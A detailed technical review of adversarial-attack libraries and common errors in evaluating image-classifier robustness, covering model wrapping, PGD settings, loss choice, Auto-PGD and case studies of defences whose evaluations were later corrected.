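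The 2020 report describes nine attacks. Most belong to the FGSM and PGD family, and several come from work on adversarial training. TPGD, for example, is the version of PGD used in the TRADES training method. It maximises the difference between the model's outputs on the original and the changed image and never uses the true label, so it does not directly search for an error. EOTPGD is for models whose output varies randomly from run to run. A single gradient from such a model is noisy, so the attack averages several before each step.

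The C&W attack is a good example of what a short implementation can leave out. In its usual form, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(f(x+\delta)_y-\max_{i\ne y}f(x+\delta)_i,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where $f(x+\delta)_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the raw score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as the model prefers the true label $y$, and κ sets how clearly a wrong label has to win. To keep the pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts $w$ with the optimiser Adam.

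The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack may settle on a tiny change that doesn't fool the model. If it is too large, the attack may succeed with a bigger change than necessary. The right value varies from image to image, so CleverHans searches for it by repeating the optimisation with different values. Papernot and colleagues mention that fixing $c$ makes the attack faster. Kim's class fixes $c$ at a value the user chooses, which is 1 in the report's example. The two libraries therefore use the same name for attacks that search with different thoroughness. A researcher who uses torchattacks with a poorly chosen $c$ may report a model as harder to fool than it is.

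### The four libraries compared

| Library | Frameworks | Scope | Computation | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, with shared attack code | Test-time attacks | Native tensors, through EagerPy | Researchers who measure and compare robustness |
| CleverHans 4 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX, with separate code for each | Test-time attacks, with folders for defences and tutorials | Native tensors | Researchers who publish robustness benchmarks |
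| ART | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, MXNet and several libraries for conventional models | Test-time, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks; defences, detectors and metrics | NumPy arrays in and out, with native versions of some attacks | Researchers, and developers who secure models in use |
| torchattacks | PyTorch | Test-time attacks | Native tensors | PyTorch users who want a simple call |

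Speed affects the quality of an evaluation as well as its convenience, because a group with limited GPU time can search for longer if the attack runs natively. Of the four libraries, ART is the natural choice for a random forest or another conventional model. All four work for a PyTorch image classifier, so the choice there depends more on how well each one implements the attack.

### Three smaller PyTorch libraries

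Later comparisons also draw on smaller collections. AdverTorch, from the Canadian laboratory Borealis AI, separates the model, the loss and the search so that users can replace one without rewriting the others. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) introduced it in *advertorch v0.1* with fast adversarial training in mind. DeepRobust, from Michigan State University, attacks models of graph data as well as image classifiers (Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), *DeepRobust*). Its PGD starts from the original image, so in CleverHans' terms it is BIM. AdvLib, which Jérôme Rony started in November 2020, holds both fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Rony also helped to design *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024)), which compares attack implementations like his own.

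## How the model is connected to the attack

A gradient-based attack treats the model as a function from images to class scores. Correct attack code can still search badly if that function breaks one of five conditions:

- The pixel values lie in the range that the user declared.
- Any normalisation happens inside the function, so that the budget is in the same units as the pixels.
- The scores are logits, not probabilities.
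- The model is in evaluation mode.
- The gradient passes back through every step that processes the image before it reaches the network.

Breaking one of them often produces no error message. The attack runs to the end but finds few adversarial examples, so the model's measured robust accuracy is high.

### Pixel range and normalisation

Foolbox's older documentation gives 0 to 1 and 0 to 255 as the usual pixel ranges. If a network expects values from 0 to 255 and the user sets the budget to 8/255, the attack can change each pixel by only 0.03 of a brightness step, and it fails on almost every image. If the images run from 0 to 1 and the user sets the budget to 8, the attack can replace any picture with any other, and robust accuracy falls to zero. People are more likely to look for a mistake when a promising defence scores zero than when it scores high.

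Normalisation causes a subtler error. A Foolbox tutorial for a network trained on ImageNet subtracts the channel means 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and divides by the standard deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. If the user normalises the images first and then runs an attack with a budget of 8/255, the attack can change a red value by only 8/255 × 0.229, or about 1.8/255, on the original scale. This is less than a quarter of the intended budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. The correct budget on normalised inputs would be about 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue, so no single number is exactly right for all three.

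A wrong range can also make the model look less robust than it is. After this normalisation, red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. An attack that clips them to between 0 and 1 raises every below-average value to the average and flattens the brightest areas. These changes far exceed the perturbation budget, and any errors they cause count as successful attacks.

Measuring the model's accuracy on unaltered images through the wrapper catches some of these mistakes. The Foolbox tutorial does this for one image, printing the predicted class beside the true label. The check would probably catch an image normalised twice, but it would miss a budget in the wrong units, because the unaltered images still reach the network in the form it was trained on.

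Published budgets raise the same problem with units. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states L2 changes as a root-mean-square value per pixel, which for an ImageNet picture is several hundred times smaller than the Euclidean length. Copying its budget of 0.005 into a library that expects the Euclidean length would allow almost no change to the image.

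### Why a saturated softmax stops the search

The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient for the pixels is a sum over the classes:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \nabla_x L=\sum_i\big(p_i-[i=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The term $[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the model is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every factor in the sum is tiny. In exact arithmetic, that would not hurt an attack such as FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. But networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. For a model with two classes, the factors are as follows.

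| Lead of the true class's logit | Exact probability of the other class | Computed factor, true class | Computed factor, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 | 0 |

When the true logit leads the other by 20, the gradient still pushes the other logit up but no longer pushes the true one down. When the lead is 400, the whole gradient is zero, no matter how sensitive the logits are to the pixels. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD stays at its starting point.

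A user can accidentally lose the gradient by attacking a network that ends in a softmax layer. PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies softmax again, so the attack differentiates through both, and the gradient through the first may round to zero. If the network returns logits, an attack can maximise the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true one. The derivatives of that difference with respect to the two logits are 1 and −1, however confident the model is.

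### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the training method that the Boundary Attack broke, saturates the softmax in this way. The defender trains the network with a softmax that divides the logits by a "temperature" such as 100, and the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 when using the network, but the logits stay large, so a gap of 4 between the top two logits becomes a gap of about 400.

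Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence on MNIST by modifying JSMA, the attack that the defence's designers had used. They divided the logits by the temperature before the softmax, made two other minor changes, and found the distilled network no harder to fool than an ordinary one. They also explained why the original JSMA fails on distilled networks even though it uses logits. It gives a change in any wrong class's logit the same weight, even if that class has practically no chance of winning, and large logits make this flaw worse. Using logits therefore keeps the gradient from vanishing, but an attack can still fail if it weights them badly.

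Pintor and colleagues later rebuilt a distilled MNIST classifier and attacked 100 test images. PGD with 50 steps on the softmax output left a robust accuracy of 95%. Using the logits instead lowered it to 1%. AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step size, left 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss computed from logits, so better tuning did not help while the attack used the softmax output. Each image counts for one percentage point, but sampling error can't explain a fall from 95% to 1%. The perturbation budget is less clear, since the appendix gives 0.3 and the main text 0.5. At 0.5 a classifier can't beat guessing, so the low final score would be unremarkable, and a working attack could not have left 95%.

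### Saturation inside the network

Layers other than the softmax can also saturate. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) added a training penalty that pushed the network's units towards the flat parts of their response curves. They took the idea from the branches of nerve cells, which often behave like switches. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, their three types of network kept between 94.4% and 98.5% accuracy, compared with 0% to 5.6% for the same types without the penalty.

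A sigmoid unit with output $s$ has slope $s(1-s)$. At an input of 4, the output is 0.982 and the slope is 0.018. At an input of 20, the output rounds to exactly 1 and the slope to 0.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained a similar sigmoid network and examined its gradients. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM didn't change the image at all. They then made the sigmoids less steep for the gradient computation only, and tested the resulting images on the original network. Its accuracy was 97.2% without an attack, 96.6% under plain FGSM and 1.7% under FGSM with the modified gradients. In a second network, which used ReLU units, the softmax saturated instead.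 Scaling down the softmax inputs cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, and said they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. They also tested only FGSM, while Nayebi and Ganguli had reported resistance to iterative attacks too. Still, even if the original networks were robust, an evaluation in which the attack leaves nearly every image unchanged gives no evidence of it.

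### Evaluation mode

Some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the other images in the batch instead of stored averages. The Foolbox tutorial calls PyTorch's `eval()` when loading the network to put it in evaluation mode. The wrapper in Perceptron, another robustness library, prints a warning if the model is still in training mode, because it might not be deterministic.

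Training mode can make the robustness score too low or too high. It usually makes the model less accurate, which lowers the score. But dropout weakens the attack, because each gradient comes from a slightly different network from the one that classifies the image at the next step. With batch normalisation, the same image can withstand the attack in one batch and be misclassified in another. In PyTorch, every forward pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so the attack changes the model being evaluated.

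Some defences are deliberately random and stay random in evaluation mode. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly drops units at test time. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues fixed a division by numbers close to zero, averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, and cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten, accuracy stayed below 10%.

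### Replacing a step in the backward pass

Many defences process the image before the network classifies it. If the user leaves this processing out of the wrapper, the attack searches for errors in the undefended network, and the processing may undo the changes the attack finds. But including the processing doesn't help a gradient-based attack if the processing has no useful gradient. For example, rounding pixels to one decimal place turns both 0.42 and 0.43 into 0.4, so a small change to the input usually has no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

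Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The forward pass runs the real processing step $g$, so the loss belongs to the defended model. In the backward pass, the attack uses the gradient of a smooth function that resembles $g$. If $g$ returns an image close to its input, the simplest choice is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

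In PyTorch this takes one line:

```python
x_processed = x + (g(x) - x).detach()
```

The value is exactly `g(x)`, and the slope is 1 because `detach` removes the bracket from the gradient calculation. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also found that the stand-in must stay out of the forward pass. When they used it in both directions, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend. Using it only in the backward pass cut the accuracy of a PixelDefend model to 9%, which agrees with Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free result of under 10%.

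The identity doesn't work for the backward pass when the processing changes the shape of the data. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth ramp for the backward pass instead. An encoded CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, but fell to 0% under the attack using the ramp. Their formula for recovering the encoding rounds the ramp down, which would give only zeros, when it should round up.

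### The JPEG case

JPEG compression rounds an image's frequency components, so it blocks gradients in the same way. Das and colleagues proposed compressing every image before classifying it. Since they could not compute gradients through the compression, they attacked the undefended network with DeepFool and tested the resulting images on the defended one. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the nearest decision boundary, so its images barely fool the undefended network and often fail against the defended one.

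Pintor and colleagues repeated this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.031. The transferred images left 74% robust accuracy according to their results table, but 85% according to the appendix. AutoPGD, also run on the bare network, left 51% or 70%, depending on the loss. They then attacked the whole model, using BPDA for the compression and PGD to maximize confidence in the wrong answer, and robust accuracy fell to 1%. They write 0.01% in the text, which is impossible with 100 images, because the table's 0.01 is a fraction.

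This drop isn't due to BPDA alone. Pintor and colleagues had added a second defence to the model, a "reverse sigmoid" layer that makes gradients misleading. They approximated that layer too, and they also changed the attack. The experiment shows that an attack that ignores part of the model can miss nearly all its adversarial examples, but it doesn't show how much protection the compression alone seemed to give.

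### Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The paper, accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that some of the paper's other figures could not be right.

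The Sabre paper reported about 92.7% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.6% with no attack, 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20-step PGD. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, so attacked samples can be easier to classify than clean ones. They accepted that an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could in theory defeat the model, but said that no attack is guaranteed to find the changes needed. That is true, so the 92.7% reflects the attack's failure to find them. They had also left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

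Carlini then found the cause in the code. Diallo and Patras had wrapped the filter in BPDA with the identity as its stand-in, although the filter was already differentiable. The wrapper replaced a good gradient with a poor one, which broke the condition that the gradient pass back through every processing step. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%, and to 0% when he raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was also 0%.

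The faulty line was in the file that defines the defence, so even a correct PGD implementation from Foolbox or ART would have received the same bad gradient.

Diallo and Patras responded by adding a rounding step that the paper had not described. They told Carlini that it had always been part of the defence but was not an important detail. The step rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place, using a function meant to be a differentiable form of rounding. The function returns the rounded value minus a small constant times the input, so its slope is negative almost everywhere and the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples.

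This time Carlini added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image, though against a model he had trained himself with the published code. On MNIST it succeeded on only 21%. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can't push them across 0.5, so rounding to 0 or 1 removes most of an attacker's changes. Earlier work had reported a 13% success rate against this kind of rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to add nothing. When Carlini rounded MNIST pixels to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded on every image.

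In late May 2024 Diallo and Patras released a third version of their code, with about 300 changed lines and a trained CIFAR-10 model. One line rounded the denoising network's input to eight levels, with no smooth approximation for computing gradients. The gradient was zero everywhere, so PGD could not make progress and the model appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. When Carlini disabled the line during the attack and restored it for the final test, which has the same effect as BPDA, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

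The fourth version, released on 4 June, had no rounding. Diallo and Patras said it matched their original experiments, although they had earlier told Carlini that the rounding was necessary and that they had left it out by accident. When Carlini ran their evaluation unchanged, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, while the paper had reported 93%. An attack that raises accuracy this much is probably stepping in the wrong direction, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The gradient was again pointing the wrong way, but Carlini did not establish why. He sent Diallo and Patras the adversarial examples, but reports that they were unwilling to check them by running their own model.

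## How steps, step size, restarts and loss are set

Once the model is connected correctly, the user still has to choose PGD's number of steps, step size, number of restarts and loss. A poor choice of any one of these can make the attack miss adversarial examples.

### How far the attack can move

With the L-infinity norm, one PGD step moves a pixel by at most the step size α, so $T$ steps can move it by at most $\alpha T$. If a user sets a budget of 8/255 and runs seven steps of 1/255 from the original image, no pixel can change by more than 7/255, so the attack never reaches the edge of the budget. A pixel changes by the full 7/255 only if its gradient has the same sign at all seven steps. If the gradient has the opposite sign at two of them, the pixel ends up 3/255 from its original value.

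A random start doesn't fully solve this. It changes each pixel by a random value between −8/255 and 8/255. A pixel that needs to reach the upper edge gets there in seven steps only if it starts at 1/255 or above, which happens for 7 pixels in 16. If it starts at the lower edge, it needs 16 steps. As a rough rule, the number of steps times the step size should be comfortably more than twice the budget.

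Steps can also be too large. If α is 2ε or more, each step moves a pixel to one end of its allowed interval, so the attack jumps between extreme images and can't make small adjustments. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on four robustly trained models, using seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few steps except when the step size was extremely small, and those runs did not end with better results. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be little stronger than one with 50.

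Restarts help when the outcome depends on the starting point. If a single run fools the model on some image with probability 0.2, at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Restarts add little if every run ends at nearly the same loss, and nothing if the gradient is zero everywhere. Each restart uses computing time that could go to more steps.

### What the libraries run by default

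The table gives the default L-infinity settings. The last column multiplies the steps by the step size and divides by the budget.

| Library and version | Budget ε | Step size | Steps | Starting point | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 3 (same in 3.0.2) | user supplies it | ε/30 | 40 | random | 1.3 ε |
| CleverHans 4.0.0 | user supplies it | user supplies it | user supplies it | random | depends on user |
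| CleverHans 3 (TensorFlow 1) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | random | 1.7 ε |
| ART (release 1.20.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | original image | 33 ε |
| torchattacks (current source code) | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | random | 2.5 ε |

The version numbers need some care. The online documentation for Foolbox, ART and torchattacks follows the newest code. The security-tools website AppSec Santa lists ART 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the current release. The last torchattacks version that Pintor and colleagues examined was 3.2.6, in 2022. Ecosyste.ms lists CleverHans 4.0.0 as the latest release. The entry for that release relies on an adapted copy of the CleverHans PyTorch function in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*.

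On CIFAR-10, a Foolbox user who supplies only the usual budget of 8/255 gets 40 steps of about 0.27/255. If the gradient always points the same way, about two thirds of the pixels can get from a random start to the edge of the budget in that direction. A Torchattacks user gets ten steps of 2/255, which is enough to reach the edge but leaves few steps for correcting the direction. An example in Kim's 2020 report uses two steps of 4/255 and no random start, so a pixel reaches the edge only if both gradients point the same way.

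The defaults in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox suit MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they allow almost ten times the usual budget and should bring practically any model's accuracy close to zero. Changing only the budget is a more dangerous mistake. If the user sets it to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the attack accepts the old step size of 0.1, each step is more than three times the budget, so all 100 steps jump between the extremes of the allowed range. The older CleverHans code stops the run in this case because it checks that the step size does not exceed the budget. In *CelverHans PGD model was not running*, a TensorFlow forum post, a user got an assertion error after passing a step size of 40 with a budget of 0.1.

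The documentation for Foolbox 2.3.0, *Gradient-based attacks*, describes an optional binary search that varied the budget and step size together. The search kept their ratio fixed, so it could not correct a badly chosen ratio. The PGD classes in version 3 have no such option.

None of the defaults includes restarts. ART has a setting for several random starts, but the PGD classes in Foolbox and torchattacks have no such argument.

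If the user passes no labels to PGD in ART or CleverHans 3, the attack uses the model's own predictions. When the model mislabels an image, the attack then pushes it away from the wrong label and may cause the model to classify it correctly. If this happens to 30 of 1,000 test images, an evaluation that scores all 1,000 against the true labels overstates robust accuracy by three percentage points.

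### An ensemble and a detector

Pintor and colleagues also re-tested several defences other than distillation and JPEG compression, again with 100 test images for each. They repeated the original evaluations and then corrected the attacks. One defence, by Pang and colleagues, combines several networks and uses a training penalty that encourages them to differ. The original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues repeated it with a step size of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, robust accuracy was 48%. With 100 steps, it fell to 0%.

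Starting from the original image, ten steps of 0.003 can move a pixel at most 0.030, which is 0.001 short of the perturbation limit. This shortfall matters less than the lack of room for correction. A pixel whose gradient has the opposite sign in three of the ten steps ends up only 0.012 from its original value. Pintor and colleagues changed only the number of steps, so this comparison isolates its effect.

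The second case is a defence by Yu and colleagues that uses several detectors, which measure how much a model's decision changes close to the input. Yu and colleagues had written their own version of PGD and left out the sign function. Pintor and colleagues applied one of the detectors to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was 77% with 50 unsigned steps and a step size of 0.01. It fell to 1% after they restored the sign function and doubled the number of steps to 100.

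The missing sign function probably accounted for most of the attack's weakness. Four signed steps of 0.01 could have crossed the whole budget, but if a gradient entry is 0.0001, 50 unsigned steps use less than 0.2% of it. The correction changed both settings at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The 1% applies to a single detector, not the whole defence.

The same omission affected the evaluation of deep neural rejection, a defence that adds a "reject" class to the network's outputs. Its robust accuracy was 75% under unsigned PGD. A team that included four of its designers re-tested it, restoring the sign function, adding steps and stopping the attack from pushing inputs into the reject class, and robust accuracy fell to 3%.

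### Three losses

Cross-entropy is the default loss in torchattacks and CleverHans 3. It measures how little probability the model gives to the true label, which is not quite what an attacker needs. The difference-of-logits loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares the true label directly with its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$$

With $z_i$ again the logit of class $i$, the loss is positive exactly when the model errs. Croce and Hein added a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides this difference by the gap between the highest logit, $z_{\pi_1}$, and the third highest, $z_{\pi_3}$:

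$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

A three-class example shows how they differ. Suppose the first class is the true one and the attack can reach three points.

| Logits | Model's answer | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, −5.0 | right, narrowly | 0.64 | −0.1 | −0.014 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 | right | 0.79 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2.0, 2.1, −5.0 | wrong | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

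An attack that maximises cross-entropy ranks the second point above the third, although only the third is an adversarial example. The second point spreads probability over two wrong classes, but neither becomes the most probable class. Both other losses rank the third point first and the narrow miss second.

Cross-entropy also fails when the logits are so large that the softmax saturates, as in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale using a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

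The CW loss still gives a usable gradient when the softmax saturates, but that gradient scales with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle make it useless too. The DLR loss avoids this because it is a ratio of logit differences, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. However, DLR needs at least three classes and becomes unreliable when the highest and third-highest logits are nearly equal.

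Deep neural rejection triggers this last problem, since it tends to give all classes similar scores on unusual inputs. Pintor and colleagues attacked it with Auto-PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 2% with cross-entropy but 20% with DLR. On the detector by Yu and colleagues, robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR, because the attack with DLR could not avoid rejection. Cross-entropy was the weaker loss on defensive distillation, where only it stalled on the saturated softmax, so neither loss is safe to use alone on an unfamiliar defence.

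The targeted form of DLR, for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label $t$, replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without that change, the numerator and denominator would be equal when $t$ is the third-ranked class, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to set the step size automatically. The user supplies only the number of iterations. The attack starts with large steps to explore the allowed region, then shortens them when progress slows.

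1. Set the step size η to 2ε, take one step from the starting point, and save whichever of the two points has the higher loss.
2. At each later iteration, compute the point $z$ that an ordinary PGD step of size η would reach. Move three quarters of the way to $z$, add a quarter of the previous move, and project the result back into the budget.
3. If the new point has the highest loss so far, save it.
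4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.
5. After halving η, continue from the saved point, not the current one.
6. When the iterations run out, return the saved point.

The checkpoints fall at fixed fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations:

$$p_0=0,\quad p_1=0.22,\quad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06)$$

With 100 iterations, Auto-PGD checks whether to halve its step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink so that the attack can explore first and adjust its step size more often later.

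The attack halves η at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, which at the first checkpoint means 16 or fewer of 22. The second is that the attack did not halve η at the previous checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since then. This catches a search in which many steps raise the loss slightly but a few large drops keep it from exceeding its previous best. With eight checkpoints in 100 iterations, η can shrink from 2ε to as little as ε/128.

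Returning to the saved point matters because a search with small steps stays close to where it starts. If the large steps have just led to a poor image, halving η without returning would leave the attack refining that image.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. The table shows average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the most successful PGD version, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

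| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

On average, Auto-PGD gains between 0.8 and 1.9 points over PGD with a good step size, and switching from cross-entropy to the CW or DLR loss gains more than four. The results vary widely between models. CW did 21% worse than DLR on one model and never did more than 5% better on any. For models trained for L2 robustness, the loss made little difference.

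With Auto-PGD, the user doesn't have to set the step size, decide when to reduce it or choose the weight of the momentum term. This helps most when the user would otherwise have chosen badly. For example, Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of the ensemble by Pang and colleagues to 0% with both cross-entropy and DLR, without anyone having to notice that the original steps were too short.

The user still has to choose the budget, norm, loss, number of iterations and number of restarts, and connect the model correctly. Noisy gradients also need separate treatment. Xiao and colleagues proposed a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the loss jump between neighbouring images. Auto-PGD left it with 35% robust accuracy using cross-entropy and 28% using DLR. Pintor and colleagues reduced this to 9% with ordinary PGD by averaging the gradient over 2,000 random points near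 the image, running more steps and keeping the best result.

Running Auto-PGD for too few iterations can undo some of its benefit. Croce and Hein tested it with 25 to 1,000 iterations, and they use 100 in AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. Torchattacks' version defaults to ten iterations, one restart and cross-entropy loss. With ten iterations, the published formula places checkpoints after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so most decisions about whether to halve the step size would rest on the result of a single step.

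## What an attack returns and whether it respects the bound

Auto-PGD returns the best point of its search. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found that ordinary PGD in all four main libraries returned the point from the last step. If an earlier point had fooled the model but the last one did not, the code discarded the adversarial example and the evaluator counted the image as robust.

Another mistake is to return images that exceed the perturbation budget. Discarding adversarial examples makes the measured robust accuracy too high but still a valid upper bound, whereas exceeding the budget can push it below the model's true robust accuracy, so it is no longer a valid upper bound.

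### Returning the last point

PGD can reach an adversarial example and then leave it, because it follows the loss and not the label. In the three-class example of the previous section, cross-entropy was 0.74 at a point the model got wrong and 0.79 at a point it got right, so an attack could raise the loss by moving from the first point to the second. PGD can also leave an adversarial example when its steps are too large or the loss jumps between neighbouring images.

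The faulty loop looks roughly like this. `random_start` picks the starting point, and `pgd_step` takes one signed gradient step and projects the result back into the budget around `x`.

```python
def pgd(model, x, y, eps, alpha, steps):
    x_adv = random_start(x, eps)
    for _ in range(steps):
        x_adv = pgd_step(model, x_adv, x, y, eps, alpha)
    return x_adv
```

The corrected version checks the model's answer at every point:

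```python
def pgd_best(model, x, y, eps, alpha, steps):
    x_adv = random_start(x, eps)
    best = x_adv.clone()
    found = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) != y
    for _ in range(steps):
        x_adv = pgd_step(model, x_adv, x, y, eps, alpha)
        wrong = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) != y
        keep = wrong | ~found
        best[keep] = x_adv[keep]
        found = found | wrong
    return best
```

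Once the model has misclassified an image, only another misclassified point can replace the saved one. The extra call to the model makes the code easier to read. PGD already computes the scores at every point except the last, so an efficient version needs only one more forward pass per run.

The code has to check the predicted label when choosing which points to save, because the model may still classify the highest-loss point correctly. The Auto-PGD class in Torchattacks tracks the highest loss to guide the search and separately saves the points that fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues recommend returning the point with the best loss among those that fool the model.

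A simpler remedy is to stop at the first success. The iterative attacks in version 2 of Foolbox offered this as the `return_early` option. Stopping early saves computation but tends to produce images that only just cross the decision boundary. Such images often fail to fool a different model, as DeepFool's did against JPEG compression.

An attack also has to return something for images on which it never succeeds. The function above returns the last point, while AutoAttack returned the original image. This choice doesn't affect the score of the model under attack. But some evaluators attack a simplified model and then use the resulting images to test the full defence, which an unaltered image cannot do. Pintor and colleagues class this as the same kind of error.

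### Whether the libraries have changed

Pintor and colleagues found the last-point error in eight PGD implementations: three in CleverHans 4.0.0 (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX), three in ART 1.11.0 (NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow), and one each in Foolbox 3.3.3 and torchattacks 3.2.6. They call it an implementation error, which is a little harsh, because the libraries follow PGD as researchers usually describe it, testing only the final image.

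The current PGD code in Torchattacks still returns the last point. The latest release of CleverHans is still 4.0.0, so anyone who installs the published package gets the code that Pintor and colleagues tested. Foolbox 3.3.4 came out in March 2024, according to PyUp, which tracks Python packages. The release notes collected by Safety CLI, a similar service, list a wrapper for averaging gradients over random transformations and a new momentum attack, but no change to what PGD returns.

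ART has moved from version 1.11.0 to 1.20.1, and any of the three implementations may have changed. A user can test the installed version without reading its source by running PGD from the original image for 20 steps and again for 40, with the same step size, on a deterministic model. If some image fools the model after 20 steps but not after 40, the code does not keep a successful example once it finds one. The test needs a model with a bumpy loss, because on a smooth one the two runs may fool the model on the same images whichever point the code returns.

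### How much the last point matters

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network. Pintor and colleagues repeated its original evaluation on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with 50 steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, and measured 67% robust accuracy. For 23% of the images, the attack reached an adversarial example along the way but returned a non-adversarial point.

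The corrected attack that left 9% kept the best point, but it also ran more steps and averaged the gradient, so the 58-point drop cannot be attributed to any one change. Keeping the best point would by itself have recovered the original run's 23 hidden successes and lowered its score to 44%. But averaging the gradient might have broken many of the same images, so the apparent contribution of each fix depends on the order in which the fixes are applied.

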